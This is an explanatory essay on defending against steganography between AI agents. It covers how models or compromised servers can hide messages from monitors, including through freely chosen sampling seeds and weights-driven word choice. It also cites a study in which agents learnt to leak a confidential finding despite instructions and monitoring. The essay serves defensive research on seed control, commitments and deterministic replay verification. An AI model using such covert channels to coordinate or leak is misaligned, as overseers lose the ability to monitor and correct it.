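# Denying shared randomness, shared keys and shared weights as countermeasures to AI steganography

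## What must two AI agents share before they can hide messages from a monitor?

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside text, images or other material that looks ordinary, so that observers don't know the message exists. Encryption makes a message unreadable, but anyone can see that the message is encrypted.

AI agents, which are programs in which a language model pursues a task with some independence, now exchange a great deal of text, and their operators read it to check what the agents are doing. This check is much weaker if two agents can hide messages in the text. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) explains why agents might do so, without assuming that they intend to deceive. If agents reach their goal better by coordinating in a forbidden way, but lose reward when they are caught, then coordinating in secret earns more reward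 than either behaving or coordinating openly, and training on that reward will favour it.

A defender can inspect messages for signs of hidden content. It can also try to remove whatever the two agents share that the monitor lacks, such as a secret key, a supply of random numbers or a copy of the same model. How well this works depends on what the agents need to hide a message.

### The prisoners' problem

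Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories posed the standard version of the problem in 1983. Two accomplices in separate prison cells want to plan an escape, but they can communicate only through messages that the warden's people carry. The warden reads every message and passes on whatever looks innocent.

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) traces the problem to systems for verifying a nuclear test ban, in which the host of a communication channel had to be able to check that messages contained only the agreed content. In the paper's example, every message has two valid encrypted forms that decrypt to the same text. The host decrypts whichever form arrives and finds exactly what it expected, but a receiver who knows that one form stands for 0 and the other for 1 also learns one bit. That bit lies in the choice between two equally acceptable outputs, and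 a language model makes choices of that kind all the time.

The three roles in steganography carry over to AI agents. The sender hides a message, the receiver recovers it, and the monitor reads the traffic and tries to detect or prevent this. A passive monitor only reads. An active monitor may also change messages, as postal censors did in the Second World War when they struck out harmless-looking sentences as a precaution. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn point out in *Provably Secure Steganography* that an active monitor with unlimited freedom could always prevent hidden communication by replacing each message with a new one that hides nothing. Real monitors have to leave the messages useful, so the interesting cases involve limited changes or none.

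### Tokens, seeds and entropy

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, split the process into two steps. The model first computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

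The temperature $T$ controls how probability is spread across the possible next tokens. Near zero, almost all of it goes to the top-scoring token, and higher values spread it more evenly.

The second step picks a token. One common method lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draws a random number $u$ in that range, and takes the token whose stretch contains $u$. If "big" and "large" each have probability 0.5, any $u$ below 0.5 gives "big" and any other $u$ gives "large".

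The random numbers come from a deterministic program that expands a starting number, the sampling seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same probabilities and the same seed therefore produce the same token. In practice, hardware adds rounded numbers in varying order, which shifts the probabilities slightly and occasionally changes a token. This is called numerical nondeterminism. Somebody who knows both the model and the seed can work out which token should have appeared. This helps a defender check the output, but it also helps two conspirators if they know the seed and the monitor does not.

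Entropy measures how much choice there was. In bits, it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy is exactly 1 bit for two equally likely words, but only about 0.08 bits if one word has probability 0.99 and the other 0.01. Rinberg and colleagues prove from a classical result of information theory that no scheme that always decodes correctly can hide more bits than the entropy of its output, apart from rounding up to a whole bit. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (Pang and Bai, 2025) reports an entropy of roughly one bit per token for one Mistral model. At that rate, a 500-token reply can hide at most about 500 bits, or some sixty characters of plain text, which is enough for a password.

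### A toy example with two words

Suppose an honest writer would be equally likely to use "big" or "large" at some point in a sentence. The sender and receiver agree that "big" means 0 and "large" means 1. They also share one key bit $k$, chosen by a fair coin flip and unknown to the monitor. To send the message bit $m$, the sender takes the XOR of $m$ and $k$, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ, and writes the matching word.

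| Message bit | Key bit | XOR | Word sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | big |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | large |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | large |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | big |

The receiver turns the word back into a bit and applies XOR with $k$ again, which cancels the key and leaves $m$.

"Big" appears when the key equals the message, which happens half the time whether the message is 0 or 1. Honest text has the same word probabilities, so the monitor cannot tell whether anything is hidden. Even a monitor that suspects a hidden message learns nothing about its content. A monitor that assigned probability 0.9 to $m = 1$ before reading the word still assigns 0.9 afterwards.

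Without a shared key, if the rule is public, everyone can read "big" as 0, including the monitor. One word would still prove little, since honest writers say "big" too. But a monitor that collects a hundred such words can decode them and check whether the bits spell anything. A message with more ones than zeros will also make "large" more common than it is in honest writing.

The key also has to be fresh. If the sender uses the same key bit for two words, the words match exactly when the two message bits match, and a monitor can look for that pattern. Perfect protection requires one new key bit for every message bit. Practical schemes instead stretch a short key into a long random-looking sequence, just as a sampler stretches a seed, but this gives a somewhat weaker guarantee.

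### What "undetectable" means

There are two standard definitions, and they differ in how powerful a monitor they allow.

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats detection as a statistical test. Let $P_C$ be the cover distribution, meaning the probabilities with which honest text would have appeared in the same situation, and let $P_S$ be the distribution of text with something hidden in it. Their relative entropy is

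$$D(P_C \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_x P_C(x) \log_2 \frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

This measure is zero when ordinary messages and messages with hidden content have the same distribution, and positive otherwise. A scheme is perfectly secure if the measure is zero. No amount of computing power can then help the monitor, because there is no difference to find. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages, it will also flag exactly 1% of the messages with hidden content under such a scheme.

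The toy example is perfectly secure only because the two words were equally likely. Suppose an honest writer would say "big" 60% of the time and the sender still splits evenly. The relative entropy is then about 0.029 bits per word, so a few words reveal almost nothing. But Cachin shows that over many independent words, the best test's chance of missing the hidden traffic shrinks at a rate set by the relative entropy, here roughly as $2^{-0.029n}$ for $n$ words. After a thousand words, even this small error about what honest text looks like makes detection almost certain.

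A scheme can keep a message's content secret and still fail this definition. Cachin gives an example in which the monitor can learn nothing about the message's content but can always detect its presence with one simple check on the text.

Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proposed the other definition, which limits the monitor to a realistic amount of computation. Their monitor may draw as many honest samples as it likes. It may even choose the messages for the sender to hide. It then receives either honest text or altered text and has to say which. Its advantage is the gap

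$$\big|\Pr[\text{flags altered text}] - \Pr[\text{flags honest text}]\big|$$

and the scheme is secure if, for every efficient monitor, this gap becomes negligible as the key grows longer. Hopper and colleagues prove that such schemes exist if and only if one-way functions do, that is, functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Ordinary cryptography rests on the same assumption. A defender cannot reasonably hope that encryption works and this does not.

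### From theory to machine-written text

For years these results seemed purely theoretical, because nobody knows the cover distribution of human writing. Cachin warned in 2000 that the accuracy of the model was crucial. He noted that a stream of uniformly random bits can hide an encrypted message perfectly, but that no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits.

Machine-written text removes the obstacle, since a language model computes its own cover distribution at every token. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022) gave what they believe is the first method that achieves perfect security for any cover distribution. It assumes that everyone, including the monitor, knows the distribution, and that the sender and receiver have already exchanged a private key over a secure channel. In tests on the language model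 GPT-2 and on models for audio and images, the measured relative entropy was about the size of the computer's rounding errors. It was many orders of magnitude larger for three earlier methods. The new method also generally hid more bits per step than those three, so a defender cannot count on good security slowing a sender down.

Whether the result matters in a given setting depends on what traffic is normal there. Jessica Fridrich, who studies hidden data in digital media, said in Quanta Magazine's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media* that "everything depends on what will be typical". All text between AI agents is machine-written, so that is typical traffic for them.

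The case for removing preconditions is that detection has proven limits. Improving a detector doesn't help against a perfectly secure scheme, and an efficient detector gains almost nothing against a computationally secure one. Rinberg and colleagues restate a theorem of Hopper's group: for any efficient test that wrongly flags a share $\alpha$ of honest messages, there is a scheme that the test catches with probability at most $\alpha + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the small chance of breaking the underlying cryptography. (The scheme may be slow to run.) These proofs describe a capable sender, and inspection can still catch a clumsy one. But they all rely on assumptions about the keys, seeds, models and network connections that the sender and receiver have. An operator controls many of these and can change them without having to judge whether any particular message is suspicious.

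### The preconditions

Four things recur across the literature, and they are not equally necessary.

| Precondition | Who needs it |
|---|---|
| Entropy in the messages | Every scheme |
| An agreed method of writing and reading hidden bits | Every scheme |
| A secret that the monitor lacks | Every scheme that must withstand a monitor who knows the method; only some need the sender and receiver to *share* it |
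| Knowledge of the cover distribution | Many schemes, but not all |

Entropy is the firmest of the four requirements. If only one text is possible, the sender has no choice in which to encode a bit. Hopper and colleagues require each block of text to have more than 1 bit of minimum entropy, which depends only on the probability of the most likely outcome. Low-entropy text therefore forces the sender to use longer blocks, but it doesn't stop a patient one. If the most likely token always had probability 0.99, a block would need 69 tokens to pass the threshold.

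Agents may not need to negotiate a shared method, so a monitor may have no negotiation to catch. Motwani and colleagues list the symbols in use, the encoding rule and the decoding rule as required common knowledge for every type of scheme. They add that agents can sometimes arrive at the same rule separately, by each picking the option that seems most obvious, and that approximate agreement may be enough. Two agents with similar training would plausibly find the same options obvious.

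Most defences target the secret, but the usual description of it as a key shared by sender and receiver is too narrow. The toy example shows why some secret is necessary once the method is public. Yet the oldest type of scheme in the same list by Motwani and colleagues uses no key, because the sender alters an existing text and relies on the monitor's blind spots. With public-key cryptography, only the receiver holds the secret, so the two parties need never have met. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) accordingly holds that sufficiently capable agents can do without a shared secret key as long as the channel has enough entropy. It also describes a looser kind of secret. Agents that learn to cooperate settle on one of many workable conventions, partly by accident, and an observer who cannot rerun the learning generally cannot predict or reproduce that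 convention. The operator has no key to revoke in that case, because none was issued.

Knowledge of the cover distribution is the easiest requirement to relax. Perfect security for arbitrary text assumes it, and most of the efficient schemes for language models read the model's exact probabilities, so sender and receiver need the same model with the same settings. But the scheme of Hopper and colleagues needs only the ability to sample honest text. Their proof assumes an ideal sampler that can draw independently and rewind to an earlier point. They doubted that a human could do this, but a program running a language model comes close. For sources with a limited memory of earlier output, *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) achieves perfect security given only a bound on that memory, and the rate of hidden data approaches the source's entropy. It also shows that some assumption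 about the source is unavoidable. Pang and Bai built a provably secure scheme for a model that returns only text, provided that its interface accepts a seed from the user. Concealing a model's probabilities therefore doesn't prevent this kind of steganography if customers can still set seeds.

### Three adversaries

A defence that removes one of these things may stop one attacker and have no effect on another. The choice between "big" and "large" shows how three cases differ.

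In the compromised-server case, the server runs an honest model, but an attacker controls the software around it. For example, if the honest model gives "big" and "large" a probability of 0.5 each and the recorded seed picks "big", the attacker's software sends "large" instead when the next stolen bit is a 1. Rinberg and colleagues study this case as a way to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They assume a strong attacker, who may have an accomplice outside with an arbitrarily long secret key and may control the users' prompts and even their seeds. The attacker's weakness is that the output has to differ from what the honest model and the seed would have produced. Replay verification checks for that difference by recomputing a logged response on a trusted machine.

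A model whose own weights choose the hidden content leaves no such trace. Here the model gives "large" a probability near 1 whenever it has a certain fact to pass on. Recomputing the response yields "large" again, because nothing has interfered with the computation. Rinberg and colleagues say that their scheme offers no protection when the leak is the model's intended behaviour. This adversary doesn't need an elaborate setup either. In *Despite Instructions* (2026), agents with fixed weights and no codebook learnt through repeated interaction to pass on a confidential finding, although they had instructions not to disclose it and a monitor read every message. The formal definitions are also hard to apply here, because they compare altered text with honest text, and when the model's ordinary output is itself under suspicion, someone has to specify what honest text would have been. Without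 a trusted model for comparison, a defender has no cover distribution to test against.

A third problem is an agent that can run other software. Such an agent might call an encryption program, or a second language model on a machine it controls, and copy the finished text into its message. Fixing the agent's seed or removing randomness from its sampling would not prevent this, because the choice between "big" and "large" was made outside the agent's own sampling. A replay would confirm only that the agent copied the text accurately. Motwani and colleagues list symmetric encryption and the storage of long keys among the abilities that the stronger schemes require. A language model may do these badly in its own text, but a few lines of code can do them reliably. Motwani and colleagues list restricting certain tools as a possible remedy, though Schroeder de Witt notes that tool use is also one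 of the abilities that make agents economically valuable.

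## Who should choose the random numbers used to generate text?

An operator can decide who supplies the sampling seed for text generated by its own model. This choice matters because a freely chosen seed can itself be the hidden message. The operator cannot control the random numbers in software that an agent runs elsewhere.

### A message in the seed

In the two-word example, the sender had to choose between "big" and "large". A sender who sets the seed can leave that choice to the sampler. The sender encrypts its message so that it looks like random bits and supplies those bits as the seed, and the sampler then works as usual.

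To see why reading the text doesn't help the monitor, write $G(x,s)$ for the text that a model produces from prompt $x$ and seed $s$. An honest sender draws the seed $S$ uniformly at random. Suppose a dishonest one instead sets

$$S = M \oplus K$$

where $M$ is the message, $K$ is a random key of the same length that the monitor doesn't know, and $\oplus$ is XOR applied bit by bit. $S$ is then uniformly random too, whatever the message is, so $G(x,S)$ has exactly the cover distribution and meets Cachin's condition for perfect security.

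The argument applies to any program that uses random numbers. *Protocols for data hiding in pseudo-random state* (Craver, Li and Yu) demonstrated it with the animated backgrounds of a video-chat program. For language models, *Steganography Without Modification* (Mächtle, Sander and colleagues, 2026) found that seeds in widely used text-generation software can carry a short message without changing the model, the sampling code or the output probabilities. The sender must be able to set the seed, which a defender can prevent.

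A sender who chooses the seed can convey no more bits through that choice than the seed contains. With a 32-bit seed, a given prompt has at most $2^{32}$ possible replies, so choosing among them conveys at most 32 bits, or four characters of plain text, even if the reply is 500 tokens long and has 500 bits of entropy. But the limit applies to each reply separately, so a sender who sets the seeds of a thousand replies can convey up to 32,000 bits.

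If an attacker on a compromised server also draws the seeds, it can encode stolen bits in them. Replay verification does not catch this, because the recorded seed does produce the recorded text.

### What cryptographers did about signatures

Cryptographers faced the same problem in the 1980s. A digital signature is a number that proves who sent a message, and in many schemes the signer mixes in a fresh, secret random number. One message therefore has many valid signatures. In the main scheme that Simmons analysed, a signed message takes up about $3\ell$ bits, of which $\ell$ are the message and another $\ell$ protect against forgery. By choosing the random number, the signer can fill the remaining $\ell$ bits with a hidden message. This hidden channel, which Simmons called a subliminal channel, has as much capacity as the open one. To read it, the receiver needs the signer's secret key, which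 would also let them forge the signer's signature. Mächtle and colleagues compare the random numbers in token sampling to the random number in a signature.

One remedy is to remove the choice by making the signer compute the "random" number from the message and the secret key, as several modern signature schemes do. This protects an honest signer from a faulty random number generator, but a dishonest signer can still choose the number, since nobody without the key can check how the signer arrived at it. To close the covert channel, a scheme needs unique signatures, meaning that only one signature for each message will pass verification.

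Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz's *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* recounts that Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway reached a similar conclusion about encryption. They found an essentially undetectable way to subvert any encryption scheme that draws fresh randomness for each message and keeps no record of earlier ones. They recommended schemes that keep such a record and allow exactly one valid ciphertext at each step. Their guarantee against subversion assumes that the subverted software still encrypts correctly, because an attacker willing to break the software can send the secret directly.

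Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz keep the randomness and let a second party contribute to it. Their reverse firewall is a machine between a computer and the outside world that can alter the messages passing through, typically by mixing in its own random numbers. It has to keep the protocol working, preserve the protocol's security however the computer behaves, and prevent leaks. In the test for leaks, an attacker supplies tampered software, then sees traffic that has passed through the firewall from either that software or an untampered version. If the attacker can't tell which version produced the traffic, the tampered software can't get a message out.

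The firewall knows none of the user's secrets. A user can also place several in a row, and only one of them needs to be honest. *Guarding the Signal* (Dodis, Magri and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to secure messaging. The approach requires messages in a mathematical form that an outsider can randomise without spoiling them, and someone has to control timing, since a delay can carry a bit too. Ordinary prose doesn't have such a form, but a seed does, because a second party can combine it with a random number.

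Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz also point out that if a protocol exists to let one party send another a message of its choice, no firewall can keep the protocol working while stopping that party from communicating. The same limit applies to AI agents, because an agent's reply is a message of this kind. Controlling the seed therefore does not stop a model from signalling if its weights favour "large" whenever there is something to report.

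### Cards, envelopes and collusion

*Collusion-Free Protocols* (2005) studies steganography between several parties. Lepinski, Micali and shelat wanted people to be able to play poker over a network without a trusted dealer, and without two cheats using the protocol's own messages to tell each other their cards. A secure protocol needs randomness, but randomness makes steganography undetectable, so they chose to prevent it.

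The protocol has two phases. The players generate all the randomness before the deal, when nobody has a hand to reveal. After the deal, everything the software sends is deterministic. Given a player's move, their software can broadcast only one message at each step without causing the honest players to abort. Each player must also prove that they followed the rules, and this proof has only one acceptable form.

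The players cannot choose their own secrets, because a cheat could tell an accomplice the secret in advance, and the accomplice could then read hidden information out of the proofs. Instead, each player's secret depends on unpredictable strings that the other players hand over in sealed envelopes at the end of the first phase. The secret is unpredictable as long as at least one player is honest.

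The result holds for games with a finite number of stages in which everyone sees every move, and it relies on a standard cryptographic assumption. Lepinski and colleagues prove that the envelopes, the finite length and the public moves are all necessary. If players reveal only how many cards they replace, not which ones, no collusion-free protocol exists. Cheats can still signal through their bets, which are part of the game, or by coughing.

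For AI agents, the assumption about timing is the hardest to meet. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz object that the first phase is itself a subliminal channel, which is harmless only if the players have no secrets yet. An agent that has been working for a week already has many secrets. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz also describe a later version by Alwen, shelat and Visconti, which replaces the envelopes with a mediator that relays and randomises all messages. This is closer to an AI service, whose operator already handles every message.

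### A design for AI services

These remedies suit text generation because all the intended randomness comes from one source, the seed. An operator could combine them as follows.

1. The service gives each request a number and logs the prompt, the model version and the settings.
2. A separate seed service, which neither the caller nor the text-generating server controls, draws the seed.
3. The seed service commits to the seed by logging a value that fixes it without revealing it.
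4. The sampler receives the seed and generates the reply.
5. The service logs the reply next to the commitment.
6. The seed service discloses the seed to the verifier and to nobody else. The verifier checks it against the commitment and recomputes the reply, as in the separate verification server that Rinberg and colleagues propose.

Callers should have to fix the prompt before they can learn the seed, because otherwise they could adjust the prompt until the seed gave the reply they wanted.

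A simple commitment uses a hash function $H$, which turns any input into a short fingerprint. It must be infeasible to reverse, and infeasible to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. The seed service logs

$$c = H(s \,\|\, r)$$

where $s$ is the seed, $r$ is a long random value and $\|$ means that one follows the other. Later it reveals $s$ and $r$, and anyone can recompute $c$. Without $r$, an outsider could discover a 32-bit seed by hashing all 4.3 billion possibilities.

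The commitment prevents the seed service from changing the seed after seeing the reply, but the service could still choose a meaningful seed at the start. A dishonest seed service would therefore have the same hidden channel as a dishonest caller. Two additions address this.

An auditor can contribute half of the randomness. The seed service commits to a number $a$, the auditor then announces a number $b$, and the seed is $a \oplus b$. If $a$ is 1011 and $b$ is 0110, the seed is 1101. The seed is uniformly random as long as at least one party draws its number honestly. The seed service has to commit first. Otherwise, it could wait for $b$ and pick the $a$ that gave the seed it wanted.

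The alternative is a verifiable random function. The seed service holds a secret key $sk$ and publishes a matching public key $pk$. For request number $n$ it computes

$$(s, \pi) = \mathrm{VRF}_{sk}(n)$$

where $s$ looks random to anyone without the secret key, and $\pi$ is a proof that the verifier can check with $pk$. Only one value of $s$ will pass the check for each $n$, so the seed service has nothing left to choose. This is the counterpart of a unique signature. The seed service must generate the key before it has anything to leak, as in the poker protocol, or it could try many keys and keep one whose seeds suited it. It must not choose the request numbers either.

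Retries remain a weakness with both additions. A sender who obtains $n$ replies and forwards the one it prefers can convey up to $\log_2 n$ bits through that choice. This is inefficient, since a thousand attempts give only about ten bits, but the operator should still limit retries and log the replies that senders discard.

### Who should know the seed

Even if someone else draws the seed, the operator has to decide who may see it.

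| Seed | Can the sender choose it? | Who can recompute the reply? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, drawn by another party | No | Anyone with the model, prompt and settings | Can help outsiders reconstruct private prompts |
| Secret, held by the seed service, sampler and verifier | No | The verifier | A leak could give sender and receiver a shared secret |
| Known to the sender only | Yes | Nobody but the sender | The seed can carry a message and nobody can check the reply |

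A public seed gives two conspirators no advantage over the monitor, because all three know it. It also lets outside auditors check replies if they have the model and the prompt. But it may make prompts less private. Mächtle and colleagues describe their earlier work on image generators, in which knowing the seed helped an attacker steal the prompt. Text plausibly carries the same risk, since anyone with the seed and the model can test a guess at the prompt by checking whether it produces the same reply.

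Publishing a seed that the sender chose would make matters worse, because the sender could use an encrypted message as the seed. The monitor couldn't distinguish it from a random number, but the receiver could read it directly from the log.

A secret seed suits customer traffic better, but the operator has to keep it from both agents. Several recent provably secure schemes use a seed shared by sender and receiver as their secret key, so a leaked seed could give the agents the shared key that the defence is meant to deny them. An attacker who compromises the server will see the seed, because the sampler needs it, but can't change it. If the attacker changes the reply instead, a replay can expose the difference.

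### What commercial interfaces allow

Large providers have been taking sampling controls away from callers, though not uniformly. On Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Anthropic rejects requests that change the temperature or either of two settings that limit which tokens the sampler considers. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) say these settings can also cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, which came out in October. Some older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, still accept them. The notes do not list a seed among the sampling settings.

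OpenAI's Chat Completions interface has a seed setting, but OpenAI promises only a best effort at repeatable output. A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reports that OpenAI has marked the setting as deprecated and that the newer Responses interface doesn't offer one. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page recommends Responses for new projects and warns that support for settings varies by model. Another forum thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, reports that reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, although GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when reasoning is off. Microsoft documents a seed that callers can set for OpenAI models on Azure, with GPT-4o as the example.

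A provider that removes the seed setting also removes the feature that Pang and Bai's scheme for text-only interfaces relied on. This doesn't affect models with downloadable weights, since whoever runs such a model chooses the seed. Customers of a hosted model also have to trust what the provider says about how it draws its random numbers.

Anthropic now derives some of the random numbers used to generate Claude's text from a secret key. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the key and the few preceding words determine which word the model picks when several would fit. The choices still look random to a reader, but a detector with the key can estimate how likely it is that Claude wrote the text. Raschka explains that the key and recent tokens produce a pseudorandom seed, which produces a score for each candidate token. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*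 lists the watermark for models from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, so provider-controlled randomness already works at commercial scale.

But a watermark detector can't replace replay verification. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely. This helps trace where a text came from, but a sender could change some words to carry a message and the detector might still identify the text as Claude's. The watermark is also sparse in code and factual passages, where the model has few free choices.

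### What controlled seeds cost

Users lose some reproducibility if they can't choose the seed. Developers set seeds to repeat a test or track down a fault. OpenAI never guaranteed identical results, but it said that outputs would mostly match if the settings and the system stayed the same. An operator could restore much of this by letting users rerun a logged request with its original seed, while still not letting them choose a new one.

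A million 32-byte seeds take up only 32 megabytes, and an operator that derives seeds from a key doesn't need to store them. Protecting the key is harder than storing seeds. Anyone who steals it can compute every past and future seed that depends on it, so the operator has to replace keys regularly and keep the old ones safe for as long as a verifier may need to check old logs. The logs also need protection because they contain users' prompts and replies.

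The operator also has to trust whoever draws the seeds. The operator can reduce that trust by having an auditor contribute to the seeds, which means coordinating with another organisation, or by using a verifiable random function, which adds a proof to check for each reply. If the seed service fails, text generation stops unless the operator has a fallback. A fallback that lets the server draw its own seeds would give an attacker a reason to cause the failure.

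## Does deterministic decoding remove the hiding place?

Controlling the seed stops a sender from choosing the random numbers, but a compromised server can still send words that the seed did not produce. With deterministic decoding, the same model and input always give the same output, so if a verifier also recomputes each reply, the server has no free choice of words. Deterministic decoding does little against a model whose weights hide the message, or against an agent that takes its text from other software.

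### Greedy decoding and seeded sampling

Greedy decoding, which corresponds to a temperature of zero, always takes the most probable token. Seeded sampling keeps the temperature above zero but computes the random numbers from a known seed. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe the version that most modern text-generation software uses. The software adds noise $g_i$ to the score $z_i$ of each candidate token and takes the highest total:

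$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \,(z_i + T g_i)$$

The noise depends only on the seed and the position in the text. Over many seeds, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model gave it. At $T = 0$, the noise term disappears and the formula describes greedy decoding.

Suppose a model gives "big" a probability of 0.6 and "large" 0.4. Greedy decoding always writes "big", so the choice has no entropy for anyone who knows the input. Seeded sampling writes "big" for about 60% of random seeds, but any one seed always gives the same word. The choice therefore has 0.97 bits of entropy for a monitor without the seed and none for a monitor with it. Seeded sampling preserves variety, but it only helps a defender who has the seed.

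### Why a compromised server loses its free choice

If a verifier would accept any of $N$ outputs for a request, a compromised server can convey up to $\log_2 N$ bits by choosing among them. With $N = 1$ it can convey nothing this way. Getting down to one output requires four things:

1. The verifier knows the weights, the settings, the exact input and the seed.
2. The server cannot choose or alter the recorded input and seed.
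3. Together, these values determine a single output.
4. The verifier compares all of that output with what the server sent.

The verifier needs the seed to check sampled text, but not text from greedy decoding, where the seed has no effect. Karvonen and colleagues point out that without the seed, a check can only establish that a sampled text is statistically consistent with the model, which is true of many different texts. The server must not be able to change the record, for the same reason that callers must fix their prompt before they learn the seed.

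The comparison also has to cover where the reply ends. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls a system deterministic if two runs with the same prompt and the same sampler state agree exactly for as long as both continue, even if one stops earlier. That definition is sensible for engineers, but it would let a server that could cut a 500-token reply short at any point hide about nine bits in the choice of where to stop.

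Without the comparison, deterministic decoding does not hinder this attacker, because if an operator sets the temperature to zero, the attacker's software can ignore the setting.

### Models and agents that the argument does not cover

Even with deterministic decoding, a model that hides messages through its own weights still passes a replay. Its output is fixed by its whole prompt, which may include a confidential figure, and its wording can depend on that figure. Rerunning the model on the same prompt reproduces the same wording, including any hidden message.

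Greedy decoding can make such a channel more reliable. Suppose a model chooses between "large" and "big", and gives "large" a probability of 0.9 when a confidential fact is true and 0.1 when it is false. Both cases are equally likely. With ordinary sampling, the receiver misreads one word in ten, so by the standard formula for a noisy channel, each word conveys at most $1 - H(0.1) \approx 0.53$ bits. With greedy decoding, the model always writes "large" when the fact is true and "big" when it is false, so each word conveys a full bit.

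With deterministic decoding, the defender can change the confidential fact, run the request again, and know that any difference in the reply comes from that change. But a new fact can also alter the wording of a reply that contains no hidden message, so someone still has to judge whether the difference encodes one.

An agent with tools can still take its text from elsewhere, or write several drafts and send one of them. An operator could impose deterministic decoding on every model it hosts, but not on software the agent reaches over the internet.

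### Why the same request can give different answers

Even for the compromised server, the argument assumes that the weights, input and seed determine a single output. On ordinary systems they usually don't, because of numerical nondeterminism.

Suppose a computer rounds every sum to three significant digits, and the score for "big" is the sum of 1.00 and five terms of 0.004. If the computer starts with 1.00 and adds the small terms one at a time, each addition gives 1.004, which rounds back to 1.00, so the total is 1.00. If it adds the five small terms first, it gets 0.020, and the total is 1.02. If "large" has a score of 1.01, greedy decoding picks "large" in the first case and "big" in the second. The rest of the text may then differ too, because the model continues from what it has already written.

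Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the order varies mainly because the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, varies. A common explanation is that graphics chips do many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable sequence, but repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical bits every time.

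*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with a row of four numbers and a chip with two processors. If a request arrives alone, the chip splits its row to use both processors and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If four requests arrive together, each processor takes whole rows and computes $((a+b)+c)+d$ for each. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,319 school maths problems and varied only the server load. With one model, the reply's text changed for 790 problems, though the final answer changed for only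 33.

Besides batch size, output can vary because servers split long prompts into pieces and reuse stored results from earlier requests, both of which can change the order of additions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics chips also affect the output. In reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, a small rounding difference near the start could lead to a different argument.

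Mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and send each token to only a few of them, add another cause. Karvonen and colleagues note that experts can have limited capacity, so the choice of expert for one user's token may depend on other users' text. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, suggest that rounding might also send a token to a different expert, producing a much larger difference. Replays of their two mixture-of-experts models disagreed more often than replays of their two conventional ones, but they caution that four models are too few to establish the cause.

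Numerical nondeterminism gives a compromised server back some of its freedom to choose tokens. If rounding differences could produce either of two tokens at ten places in a reply, a verifier has to accept both tokens at each place, and the server can convey up to ten bits through its choices. A verifier can try to tell mismatches caused by rounding from deliberate ones, or the operator can remove the nondeterminism.

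### What identical output costs in speed

Thinking Machines Lab removed this variation by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip. Its batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all thousand replies about Feynman were identical.

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running language models, soon offered modes based on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's mode, which also covers seeded sampling. LMSYS, the organisation behind the post, recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility because it was significantly slower.

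Deterministic decoding is slower because a kernel with a fixed order of additions can't use the fastest arrangement for each batch, and this slows every request in the batch. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran eleven requests together and got 931 tokens per second. When one of the eleven needed deterministic output, the speed for the whole batch fell to 415.

Researchers have since found cheaper methods that keep most of the fast kernels:

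- LLM-42 generates tokens at full speed, then recomputes them in blocks of a fixed size before releasing them. If a token doesn't match, the system goes back to the last one that did. More than half of the requests needed no correction.
- CoRun processes each prompt separately and then pads every batch to the same size, so the kernels have no reason to change the order of additions.
- *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape of the batch and leaves the kernels alone.
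- Detent builds on the finding that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. Most of the variation comes from the server switching between kernels as the batch changes, so Detent fixes the few values that decide which kernel runs.

| Method | Cost compared with ordinary inference |
|---|---|
| First batch-invariant kernels, Thinking Machines Lab | 55 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 replies; 42 after an improvement |
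| SGLang's deterministic mode, LMSYS | 34% slower on average |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, Xin and colleagues | 1.59 to 6.34 times the time per token |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode, Xin and colleagues | 2.83 to 10.3 times the time per token |
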